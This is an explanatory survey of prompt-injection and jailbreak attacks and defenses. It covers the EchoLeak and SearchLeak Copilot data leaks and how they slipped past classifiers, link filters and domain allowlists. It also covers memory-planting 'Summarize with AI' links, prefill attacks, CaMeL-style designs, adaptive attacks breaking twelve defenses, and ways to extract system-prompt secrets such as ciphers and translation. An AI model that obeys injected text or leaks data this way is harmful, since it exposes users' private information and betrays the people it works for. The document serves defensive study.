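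On the three models above, J-Anchor cut the success rate of fixed prefills to 3.8 per cent or less across three sets of harmful requests. For 500-token prefills, the highest rate was 2.5 per cent. On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, 11.5 per cent of the long prefills in StrongREJECT still worked. Wrongful refusals rose by 0 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. Without the initial check for harm, Qwen3.5-4B's score on a mathematics test fell from 87 to 43 per cent.

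These results support the idea that prefills work by gradually weakening refusal. The evidence is less clear for Gemma, because adjustments in random directions stopped the attacks almost as well. Unlike the lamp shop, a provider runs the model, so it could add such a defense. But Yang and colleagues tested only small models and turned off reasoning in the Qwen models, so the method may work differently on a large model that reasons at length.

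### Distillation and encrypted reasoning

Anthropic's next restriction targeted distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A company may distill its own models, but Anthropic prohibits others from distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes industrial-scale distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. Claude's reasoning is especially valuable to these campaigns because a model trained on it can copy the steps as well as the answers.

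Anthropic argues that a model copied from Claude may gain abilities useful for cyberattacks or weapons development without Claude's safeguards. The company also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists classifiers for distillation attempts among Fable 5's new safeguards.

To keep the reasoning private, Anthropic returns it to the lamp shop's server as an encrypted thinking block, which the server can store but cannot read. When the customer sends another message, the server sends the block back with the rest of the conversation, and Anthropic decrypts the block so that Claude can build on its earlier reasoning.

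A caller could get Claude to print the decrypted reasoning from a thinking block in a visible reply by changing the conversation that preceded the block. An existing rule stopped callers from altering the thinking blocks in the latest assistant message, but they could still change the text around those blocks.

### How preserved thinking works

Preserved thinking ties each thinking block to the conversation that produced it. Suppose the lamp shop uses Claude Fable 5.2. The customer asks about her parcel, and Claude reasons, then returns an answer and a thinking block. The shop's server sends the block back with her next question. Anthropic's software checks that the system prompt, the tools and every message before the block have not changed since Claude produced it. If they haven't, Claude can use the reasoning.

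If anything has changed, the software rejects the request with an error. The developer can instead have it drop the affected blocks. Claude then answers without seeing them, and the response lists the removed blocks. Anthropic recommends dropping blocks only as a stopgap because doing so can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude produces.

The check applies to these models and accounts, including accounts that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft:

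| Model | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Older accounts | Only the same or a linked account can use the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most distillation abuse there. Tying blocks to an account makes it harder for distillers to move stored conversations to a fresh account after a ban. It also protects honest users, since a stranger who obtains a leaked conversation cannot use Claude to expose private information in the hidden reasoning. Anthropic drops blocks from unlinked accounts without returning an error.

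Anthropic also limits which models can read a block, as explained in its technical documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cannot read blocks from Claude Fable 5.1. If a developer switches from Fable to Opus, the software leaves out Fable's blocks, then restores them when the developer switches back. Such restrictions stop callers from taking an advanced model's reasoning to a weaker model with weaker safeguards.

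### A summary that fails the check

Compaction can break these rules without any bad intent. Suppose the customer is returning a dozen lamps and the conversation reaches 60 messages. To save space, the shop's server replaces the first 50 with a summary and keeps the last ten word for word. Some of those ten are Claude's replies, which include thinking blocks that Claude produced when the original 50 messages came before them. Because the summary has replaced those messages, the check fails even if the summary is accurate, and the customer sees an error.

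The shop could avoid this by sending only the summary and the customer's new message. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, notes that this never causes a mismatch because no old thinking blocks are sent back. But the shop would lose the exact wording of the recent messages, which might include an order number or a promise about a refund. Anthropic's own compaction feature, still in beta, can summarise older messages and keep recent ones intact. The company expects compaction by developers' own software to be the most common reason they need to change their code.

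Deleting dangerous text can cause the same problem. If the shop discovers that the courier's email contained an injection, it has good reason to remove the email from the history. Anthropic tells developers who do this to remove every later thinking block as well, and gives the same advice for deleting secrets and personal data. Removing those blocks would make sense even without the check, because Claude's later reasoning may have repeated a secret or relied on the injected instruction.

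### Adding instructions without editing old ones

A shop may also need to change its rules during a conversation. Editing the original system prompt would invalidate the existing thinking blocks and force Anthropic's software to process the conversation again instead of using a cheaper stored copy. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes an alternative, in which the developer adds a system message where the new rule starts to apply.

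If the courier goes on strike, the shop can add a message telling Claude not to promise delivery dates. The message has the developer's authority, so it outranks the customer's requests. It also outranks older system messages. The shop can also set a reminder to last for one turn. Anthropic's software then hides the reminder from Claude after the next user message, but the shop must keep sending it back unchanged so that the history still matches.

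The same method can add or withdraw tools. When outside text arrives, the lamp shop can add a message that withdraws its address tool from that point on, and the earlier thinking blocks remain valid. Because the tool runs on the shop's own computers, the server should also refuse any call to it after that.

Putting text from outsiders in these system messages is dangerous. If the shop's software copied the courier's note into one, an instruction in the note would gain the developer's authority. That mislabeling would be worse than most of those that He and colleagues exploited in coding agents. Anthropic tells developers never to put tool output, retrieved documents or web content in a system message.

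Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to resist injections in tool results, and these models may ignore even a genuine, correctly labeled system message that comes directly after a tool result. If the user types something while one of these models is working, the developer should pass it on in the user message, after the tool result.

### Where to put untrusted text

Anthropic advises developers to deliver third-party content only in tool results, because it trains Claude to be skeptical of instructions there. It also advises them to tell Claude where the content came from, encode it as JSON, and state in the system prompt that such content cannot override their rules or the user's request. Developers should keep their own instructions out of tool results, since Claude may ignore them there or report them as an injection.

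The lamp shop could follow this advice with the courier's email by giving the customer a separate upload box and giving Claude a tool to read what she uploads. The tool would return a JSON record with the sender, the subject and the body in separate fields. Before passing the record on, the shop could have a small model check it for instructions aimed at the assistant. Some customers will still paste emails into the chat, and the shop cannot reliably separate their words from the courier's.

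The advice also depends on how well the training works, and Edelman and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 5 raise doubts about that. JSON encoding should disrupt some of the layouts their attacks copied, because it rewrites quotation marks and line breaks, but it doesn't change the wording. Like David C, Anthropic therefore also advises developers to limit what the model can access.

### Costs to developers and gaps in the check

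Anthropic created problems for honest developers when it removed prefill. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, the developer ProAndMax complained that Anthropic had given no deprecation period and that replacing prefills throughout a large program takes time. ProAndMax wrote software that converts each prefill into an instruction in the system prompt. In *Bug*, a report on a Google developer forum, a user said that sessions in Google's Antigravity kept failing partway through a task. The user had spent 130 credits without getting a useful result, and suspected that Antigravity was ending the conversation with an assistant message.

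The limits also constrain safety researchers, who use prefills to place a model partway through a harmful course of action and see whether it continues. Wang and colleagues could run their main experiments only on models whose interfaces accept prefills, which now excludes the newer Claude models.

Anthropic handled preserved thinking more carefully. It introduced the check in stages, let developers drop blocks instead of receiving errors, and published instructions for common changes. Developers who keep their history unchanged also pay less, because Anthropic can reuse stored prompts more often. Most developers can probably adapt with a few days of programming. The benefit is harder to judge because Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how much distillation the check prevents. Distillers can still train on Claude's visible answers.

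The check offers little protection against invented history. It applies only when a request contains a thinking block, so a caller can write an entire false conversation without one. A caller can also add a false reply to a real conversation, because Anthropic lets developers insert another provider's reply at the end of the history, and Claude's earlier thinking stays valid. A many-shot attack inside a single new user message also passes the check.

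If a lamp shop keeps its chat history in the customer's browser, the customer could delete the thinking blocks and forge a reply in which the assistant promises a refund. Strands Agents advises developers to have their own application build the history and keep it in storage that only the application can write to. This would stop the customer from forging the assistant's replies, whichever model the shop used.

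Neither measure would stop the thief who wrote the courier's email. The email already contained the hidden instruction when Claude first read it, and the shop's server sends it back unchanged each time, so the history passes the check.

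## Microsoft 365 Copilot and documents that carry instructions

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, an attacker's email can reach the model without the user pasting it into the chat. When an employee asks a question, Copilot's software searches the mail, files and messages she is allowed to open and adds the relevant passages to the context window. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets a model answer questions about documents that weren't in its training data. Because the search includes her mail, anyone who can email her can also get text into the context window.

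In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security used this opening to get confidential data out of Copilot and privately reported the flaw, which they called EchoLeak, to Microsoft. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the details came out on 11 June under CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software flaws.

### How EchoLeak got past three safeguards

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that starts when an employee receives an email that looks like normal business correspondence but contains instructions for the model. Later the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, perhaps about a project, and the search picks up the email along with internal documents. The model follows the email's instructions and writes the most sensitive details in its context window into the web address of an image in its reply. The employee's browser requests that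 address to show the image, which sends the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft had three safeguards against this. A classifier checked incoming text for injections, but the attacker had worded the instructions as a request to the human recipient, and the classifier let them through. Copilot's software also removed outside links from replies, but it missed links written in a less common format. A content security policy limited the domains from which the page could load images. The attacker's server wasn't an allowed domain, but the policy did allow a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, so Microsoft's own server passed the data on. The attacker also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the most suspicious thing the employee might see was a broken image.

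Reddy and Gujral call this attack the first known prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in real use, but Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. Those products all combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts.

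Microsoft said that no attacker had exploited the flaw, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported at the time. This is the company's own account, and it holds many of the records that could contradict it. The flaw was still serious, with severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

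### Defenses that lower the odds and defenses that give a guarantee

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* divides the company's defenses into two kinds: probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic defenses, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does.

Spotlighting is a probabilistic defense that changes outside text to signal its source to the model. It has three modes. If the lamp shop used delimiting, its software would put a random marker before and after the courier's email. With datamarking, it would put a special character between the words of the email, marking it throughout. With encoding, it would convert the email into a standard code such as base64, which the model can decode but which looks nothing like the customer's own words. In each mode, the system prompt instructs the model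 not to obey anything in the marked text.

The model may still follow the thief's instruction in any of these modes, just as style outweighed role markers in Ye and colleagues' tests. Some modes also interfere with the task more than others, since a model that has to decode an email before summarising it has more chances to make a mistake.

Microsoft also offers developers a classifier called Prompt Shields, which scans outside content for injections. Microsoft trains it on known techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. When it flags something, the developer's application has to block the prompt or take some other precaution. Prompt Shields is probabilistic too, and EchoLeak got past a classifier of the same general type.

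Because some injections will get through, Microsoft also tries to limit the damage. After security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a model could leak data through an image's address, Microsoft blocked that route and later others, such as certain untrusted links. A company can also label its most sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. Copilot needs the user's approval for some actions. For example, it can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

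| Defense | What it does | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Careful system prompt | Warns the model about outside text | Lowers the odds |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Lowers the odds |
| Prompt Shields | Detects likely injections | Lowers the odds |
| Access limits on files | Keeps chosen files from Copilot | Guarantee for those files |
| Blocked images and links | Closes a route out | Guarantee for that route, if the block has no gaps |
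| User approval | Makes a person confirm an action | Depends on the person noticing |

A year after EchoLeak, the security company Varonis found another way to take data from Copilot. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and a prompt in the link makes Copilot search her mailbox and put what it finds in an image address. Microsoft's software was supposed to turn such images into harmless text, but it did so only after Copilot had finished its reply, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The content security policy failed much as it had in 2025, this time because it listed Bing, whose image search would fetch an outside address.

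Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates SearchLeak as critical, records no exploitation and says it has already been fully mitigated. By then Varonis had also reported a third one-click flaw in Microsoft's Copilot products, which its *CoSnitch* describes. Microsoft learned of this flaw in December 2025 and released the patches on 18 August 2026.

Deterministic blocks are still a reasonable idea. If the page could not contact an outside server, either directly or through a Microsoft service, no wording in an email could leak data through an image. But Microsoft has to check every domain on its list for services that pass requests on, and it has twice missed one.

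### Links that write the user's prompt

SearchLeak began with an ordinary feature of many assistants. A web address can contain a prompt, and clicking it opens the assistant with the prompt already filled in. Businesses have started to use this for marketing by putting a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. The button's link asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant keeps memories between conversations, that instruction may affect its later advice.

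Microsoft (2026) looked for such links in email traffic for 60 days. It found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All of the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts planted whole paragraphs of advertising. Websites can easily add the buttons with ready-made tools, which their makers promote as a way to get into an assistant's memory.

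Suppose a rival lamp seller puts one of these buttons on its guide to reading lamps. The customer clicks it, gets a useful summary, and forgets about it. When she asks her assistant a month later where to buy a lamp, it recommends the rival, and she has no reason to connect the recommendation with the click.

Spotlighting does little against a prompt that comes from a link, because the prompt arrives as the user's own message. Under OpenAI's chain of command, it would have a user's authority, even though the user didn't write it and may not have read it. A provider could fix this by treating prompts from links as third-party content until the user confirms them, but this would add a step for everyone who uses such links honestly.

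Microsoft counted attempts, not how many memories changed or how many people got worse advice. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behavior reported in Copilot. But planted memories can work. Rehberger's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, on the blog Embrace The Red, describes attacks on Copilot, including one on its memory, and Microsoft patched those too. Microsoft advises users to check where a link leads before clicking, and to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognize.

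### A design that keeps outside text from choosing actions

A developer can also accept that a model reading an email may follow malicious instructions in it, and give that model no power to act. Willison proposed a version of this in 2023, in which one model reads untrusted text without access to tools and a second model uses the tools without ever seeing that text. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich turned the idea into a working system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

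Suppose the lamp shop used CaMeL, and the customer uploaded the courier's email and asked when her lamp would arrive. A planning model reads her question and the descriptions of the shop's tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that opens the upload, has a second model extract the delivery date, looks up the order and returns both results. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, then runs the program. The second model may be misled by the thief's hidden line, but it can only return a value to the program. Since the program never calls the address tool, the hidden line can't redirect the parcel, though the customer may still get the wrong date.

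If she asks the shop to send the lamp to the pick-up point named in the email, the program has to call the address tool with a value from the email, and the thief could supply his own address. To guard against this, the interpreter records where each value came from and checks the shop's policies before each tool call. The shop could forbid any address from an outside document or require the customer to approve it.

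CaMeL trusts whatever the user types. If she pastes the email into her question, the planner treats the hidden line as part of her request, and CaMeL no longer protects her from it. CaMeL also trusts a prompt from a "Summarize with AI" link, so it doesn't protect her from instructions there either.

### How well CaMeL works and what it costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, the set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that Edelman and colleagues also used. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original result by saying that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests also found that it stopped nearly all attacks, but that it reduced task performance much more.

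*SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's own system completed 59. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models and compared its results with and without the policy checks.

| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
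|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw, all tasks | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | 0 of 588 | 37.5% with both models |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | 5 of 622 | 67% and 71% |

With the policies off, the planner's fixed program provides nearly all the protection. Garby and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the banking attacks need a tool that the user's task would never call, so the fixed program should stop them before any policy applies. But two of the five successful attacks came from that group. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, so the planner wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file requested.

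The policies stop such attacks, but they also block legitimate requests of the same form, such as paying a bill from the details on the invoice. A normal agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected in a document, but CaMeL runs a fixed program and can only follow paths that the planner included in advance. This caused most of the failed tasks that Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) examined in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The planner also needs the format of each tool's results before it sees any, so developers have to write more detailed tool descriptions. Differences in setup like this may explain part of the gap between the original result and SecureClaw's.

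CaMeL reduces task completion less with stronger models. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without policies, so the completion rate would probably fall further in a real deployment.

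### What has followed CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues mainly studied what happens when several CaMeL agents work together. CaMeL did not prevent the mislabeling that He and colleagues exploited in coding agents, where outside text gains a user's authority when one agent passes it to another. In one test, an instruction planted in a database made the receiving agent email job applicants' details to an outsider, although each agent had individually followed CaMeL's rules.

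The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts. The planner receives the instruction but can't read the other part, which holds anything that came from a tool. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Two older models accounted for almost all of the successful attacks without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any added defence, which may be due more to weak attacks than to the model's robustness.

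Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can leak secrets even though it records where values come from. For example, a program might set a variable to "rich" and change it only if a customer's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and CaMeL leaves the variable marked as public because no secret data was used to set it. But anyone who reads the variable can tell that the balance is high.

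They built a replacement, Randori, in a small programming language and gave a computer-checked proof that the language protects against such leaks. Randori completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and across three models only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. It did this partly by letting the planner approve particular uses of outside data in advance. Both successful attacks exploited that permission. The user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. A record of data sources cannot settle whether to allow such a payment, because the user did authorise the agent to follow the file.

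Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, since the planner can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a long program in advance, with branches for everything the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice. The agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add new actions but could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent followed a legitimate branch to a malicious site.

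Other researchers have tried to avoid the fixed plan. *Kairos* (2026) reports completing 84.6 per cent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with one open model, compared with 87.0 per cent without a defense and less than half with CaMeL. On a harder set of open-ended tasks, Kairos completed 37.1 per cent under attack, compared with 55.5 per cent for the undefended agent. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defenses and found that most were insecure or made agents less useful, though some that restrict an agent's actions held up.

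### Reducing a flaw that may never go away

CaMeL is consistent with David C's argument, in the National Cyber Security Centre post, that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C cites it as one of the first major works on the right approach, because it limits the consequences of confusing the model, which remains as easy to confuse as before.

David C wants developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to ask what the worst result would be. If they can't accept the risk that remains after their precautions, a language model may be the wrong choice. A hospital that lets a model change prescriptions probably can't accept that risk, although a lamp shop can tolerate an occasional misdirected parcel. David C also warns against products that promise to "stop" prompt injection and against filters that look for known attack phrases, because an attacker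 can reword the phrases endlessly. Logging failed tool calls is more useful, since an attacker usually needs several tries.

The post includes a simple rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. This would have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot would have lost access to internal files as soon as an outsider's email entered the context window. But it would also have stopped Copilot from telling an employee whether a supplier's offer fits her department's budget, which is the sort of question companies buy Copilot to answer. CaMeL tries to keep both the security and the usefulness by separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text, but the benchmark results show that it still loses some usefulness.

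David C's larger worry is that companies are adding language models to their products before learning to protect them, as many websites did with databases. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after those websites had come to depend on databases, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better habits. The string of Copilot flaws supports this worry, though so far outside researchers seem to have found them before criminals did.

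### Whose flaw it was

An outsider would have written the EchoLeak email, and an employee's question would have brought it into the context window. Microsoft still treated the flaw as its responsibility. It issued the CVE entry itself, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* carries a tag for services that only the vendor hosts. This was sensible because the employee would have been using the product as intended, and only Microsoft could change the link filter or the list of domains.

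Microsoft treats a successful injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security, for instance by leaking data or taking an action the user didn't intend. An email that only makes Copilot's summary sillier wouldn't qualify. The marketing links are less clear-cut. Microsoft blamed the companies that wrote them and gave users advice, but it also deployed protections. When SearchLeak used the same kind of link to steal data, Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE number and fixed it.

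Microsoft both built and ran the Copilot application, so it could not pass the problem to anyone else. In the lamp shop example, the provider runs the model, but the shop controls the address tool. If the thief's email redirected a parcel, the shop would by the same reasoning be responsible for fixing the flaw, because it chose to let the model change an address after reading a stranger's email. Who should pay for the lost lamp is a separate question, which didn't arise with EchoLeak because Microsoft reported no victims.

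## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier because the researchers worded their email as a request to a person. A developer who tests a defence only against known injections can easily miss a weakness like this. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the injected text in response to the particular defence. Many defences that stop nearly every injection on a fixed list fail against such an attacker.

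### Why a fixed list overstates safety

Suppose the lamp shop adds a warning about outside text to its system prompt, runs 500 published injections against its assistant, and finds that five work. This 1 per cent success rate is not a good estimate of a thief's chance, because the published injections target other applications, and often older models. The thief can open the shop's chat window as an ordinary customer, see how the assistant responds to a first draft, and rewrite it until it works.

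Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on two small open models. They first tried one fixed jailbreak for each of 300 harmful requests. They then used another model to make up to ten attempts at each request, revising its prompts based on the replies. Their strongest defence marks the user's text, adds a safety reminder and has the model review its own reply. On Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed jailbreaks got past this defence on 9.7 per cent of requests, and the adaptive attacker did so on 45.0 per cent.

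The fixed list could also mislead a developer choosing between defenses. On Llama-3.1-8B, fixed jailbreaks succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against a safety reminder and 7.0 per cent against spotlighting, a method Microsoft uses to mark untrusted text. With ten attempts, the rates rose to 16.3 per cent against the reminder and 31.3 per cent against spotlighting, so spotlighting failed about twice as often even though it had looked slightly better on the fixed list.

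Attacks also transfer poorly from one model to another. Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model and replayed them once on Llama with the same defence. Only 7 per cent worked. A list of attacks collected from one model may therefore make another model look safer than it is. NIST, the US standards agency, also advises that tests of agent hijacking need to be adaptive.

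### Twelve defenses tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this kind. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO are defences that change the prompt. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimized against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign retrain the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are detectors that screen text for attacks.

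The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and treats a failure as evidence of an injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON attributes them to the outside text.

Nasr and colleagues attacked all of these defences with the same basic loop of proposing a text, scoring the result and revising the best attempts. In some tests, people wrote the proposals. In others, a language model either rewrote earlier attempts, which the researchers call search, or trained on its own successes through reinforcement learning. Against RPO, they also used the target's internal calculations to choose tokens.

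The search method ran on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, with up to 800 tries at each. The success rates below are the share of scenarios in which the attack worked. The search method counted as working in a scenario if at least one try succeeded.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
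| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so it could not show which defenses helped. Nasr and colleagues conclude from their search attacks that defenses based on prompting make models no more robust, and the results for Gemini fit that conclusion. On GPT-5 Mini, however, spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75 to 47 per cent. That looks like real help, although the researchers expect that a larger search budget would overcome it.

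PIGuard did best on Gemini, but Gemini then completed only 39 per cent of ordinary tasks. A successful injection can look like routine office text, so a detector strict enough to catch it will also block innocent messages. Bayoumi and colleagues had a related problem with an early design that defended only the requests a classifier flagged. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73 per cent of the successful attacks.

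The retrained models did no better. Search succeeded against a 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model in 96 per cent of scenarios, while the fixed attack succeeded in 5 per cent. Reinforcement learning succeeded on every StruQ case the researchers tried, usually by imitating a system message, and on every harmful request they put to Circuit Breakers. Its success rate against RPO was 98 per cent. Against Data Sentinel, it made the target perform the attacker's task with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

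Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar systems, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Their results are therefore evidence against relying on prompts, training or detectors alone, but not against designs that restrict what the agent can do.

### What the human testers added

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search method attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. The comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

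Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, 1.1 per cent succeeded on GPT-5 with medium reasoning, and the rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro without extended reasoning rounded to zero. A defence can therefore stop nearly every attempt and still be broken at least once in every scenario.

A larger contest described by NIST had a similar outcome. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack against every leading model. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer.

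### Secrets in a system prompt

These contests mostly concerned indirect injection. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) studied direct attacks, in which a user tries to extract secrets. They put an access token, a database ID and an escalation code into a system prompt, and had an attacking model send ten prompts per round. After each round, the attacker rewrote its best prompts, built on wording that had worked, and tried strategies it had neglected. The attacker and target were both Gemini 2.5 Pro with safety filters off.

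Deep and colleagues gave 0.30 points for each secret that appeared in a reply, 0.10 for the assistant's name, and 0.05 for each copied run of at least seven words. They counted a defense as broken at 0.9 points, the value of all three secrets.

| Defense | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Pattern filter and classifier on the input | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
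| Stated priorities for system and user text | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Check on the output | Not in 500 rounds |
| All defenses together | Not in 500 rounds |
| All except the output check | Not in 500 rounds, but with small leaks |

None of the defended versions leaked all three secrets in the first 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them look much safer than they were. Scores usually stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so it is hard to predict from early results when a defence will fail.

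Deep and colleagues conclude that application code should enforce security, since only the output check had a perfect record. That conclusion is reasonable, but the perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the check blocked replies that contained pieces of the system prompt and the scoring counted only such replies as leaks. If the model had encoded a secret, the check would have let the reply through and the scoring would not have counted a leak. The researchers acknowledge this gap. They also report a total of 15,000 attacks, although they describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

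The last row of the table also complicates the claim that every defense relying on the model broke. Without the output check, the combined defenses leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the highest score was 0.10. Revealing a single secret word for word would have scored 0.30, so no attack did that. Combining imperfect defenses apparently helped a great deal, at least in that run.

Another test used models with their normal safeguards but no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal them all in one reply. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have been better at resisting attacks, worse at attacking, or both.

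### What an exact-match check can catch

The lamp shop could add an output check with a few lines of code. Its server would search each reply for LAMP20 and withhold any that contained it. A customer can think of endless ways to persuade the model, but none affects the search, which only compares characters. The server must search the whole reply before sending any of it. In SearchLeak, Microsoft's software made images harmless only after the browser had requested them.

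The check catches only one spelling of the code. A customer could ask for the code backwards, with a dash between the characters, or in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places and would produce YNZC20. The model could also paraphrase it as "what this shop sells, then the number of your fingers and toes", or answer yes-or-no questions about one letter at a time. The shop can remove punctuation and decode common ciphers before searching, but it cannot list every way to convey six characters.

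The check would also stop the assistant from giving LAMP20 to a customer whose parcel is two weeks late, so it is still better to have ordinary software issue the code. The check is more useful as a backup for known strings that must be in the context window, such as an internal account number. It can't catch a false promise of a refund, because such a promise has no fixed wording.

### One secret and 363 models

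*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, November 2026) reports a study called Nevan, which tested many more models but no added defenses. The researchers took all the text models that OpenRouter listed on 6 October, 363 after removing duplicates, and gave each the same random 16-character code with orders never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to extract the code. Only exact copies of the code counted as leaks.

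The agent obtained the code from 296 models and failed with 50, a success rate of 86 per cent. Another 17 models were unavailable or unsuitable for testing. Including four models released later, the agent made 300 captures. In 170 of these it used a language other than English, most often by asking for a French translation or paraphrase.

These figures count a model as failing after one successful attack, so they show how many models can fail but not how often a typical customer would succeed. The agent tried further techniques only on models that had resisted the earlier ones. A little-used role-play model counted as much as a leading one. Models might also protect a string labeled as a customer's password better than one with no stated purpose. The 50 models that never failed might still fail against techniques the agent didn't try.

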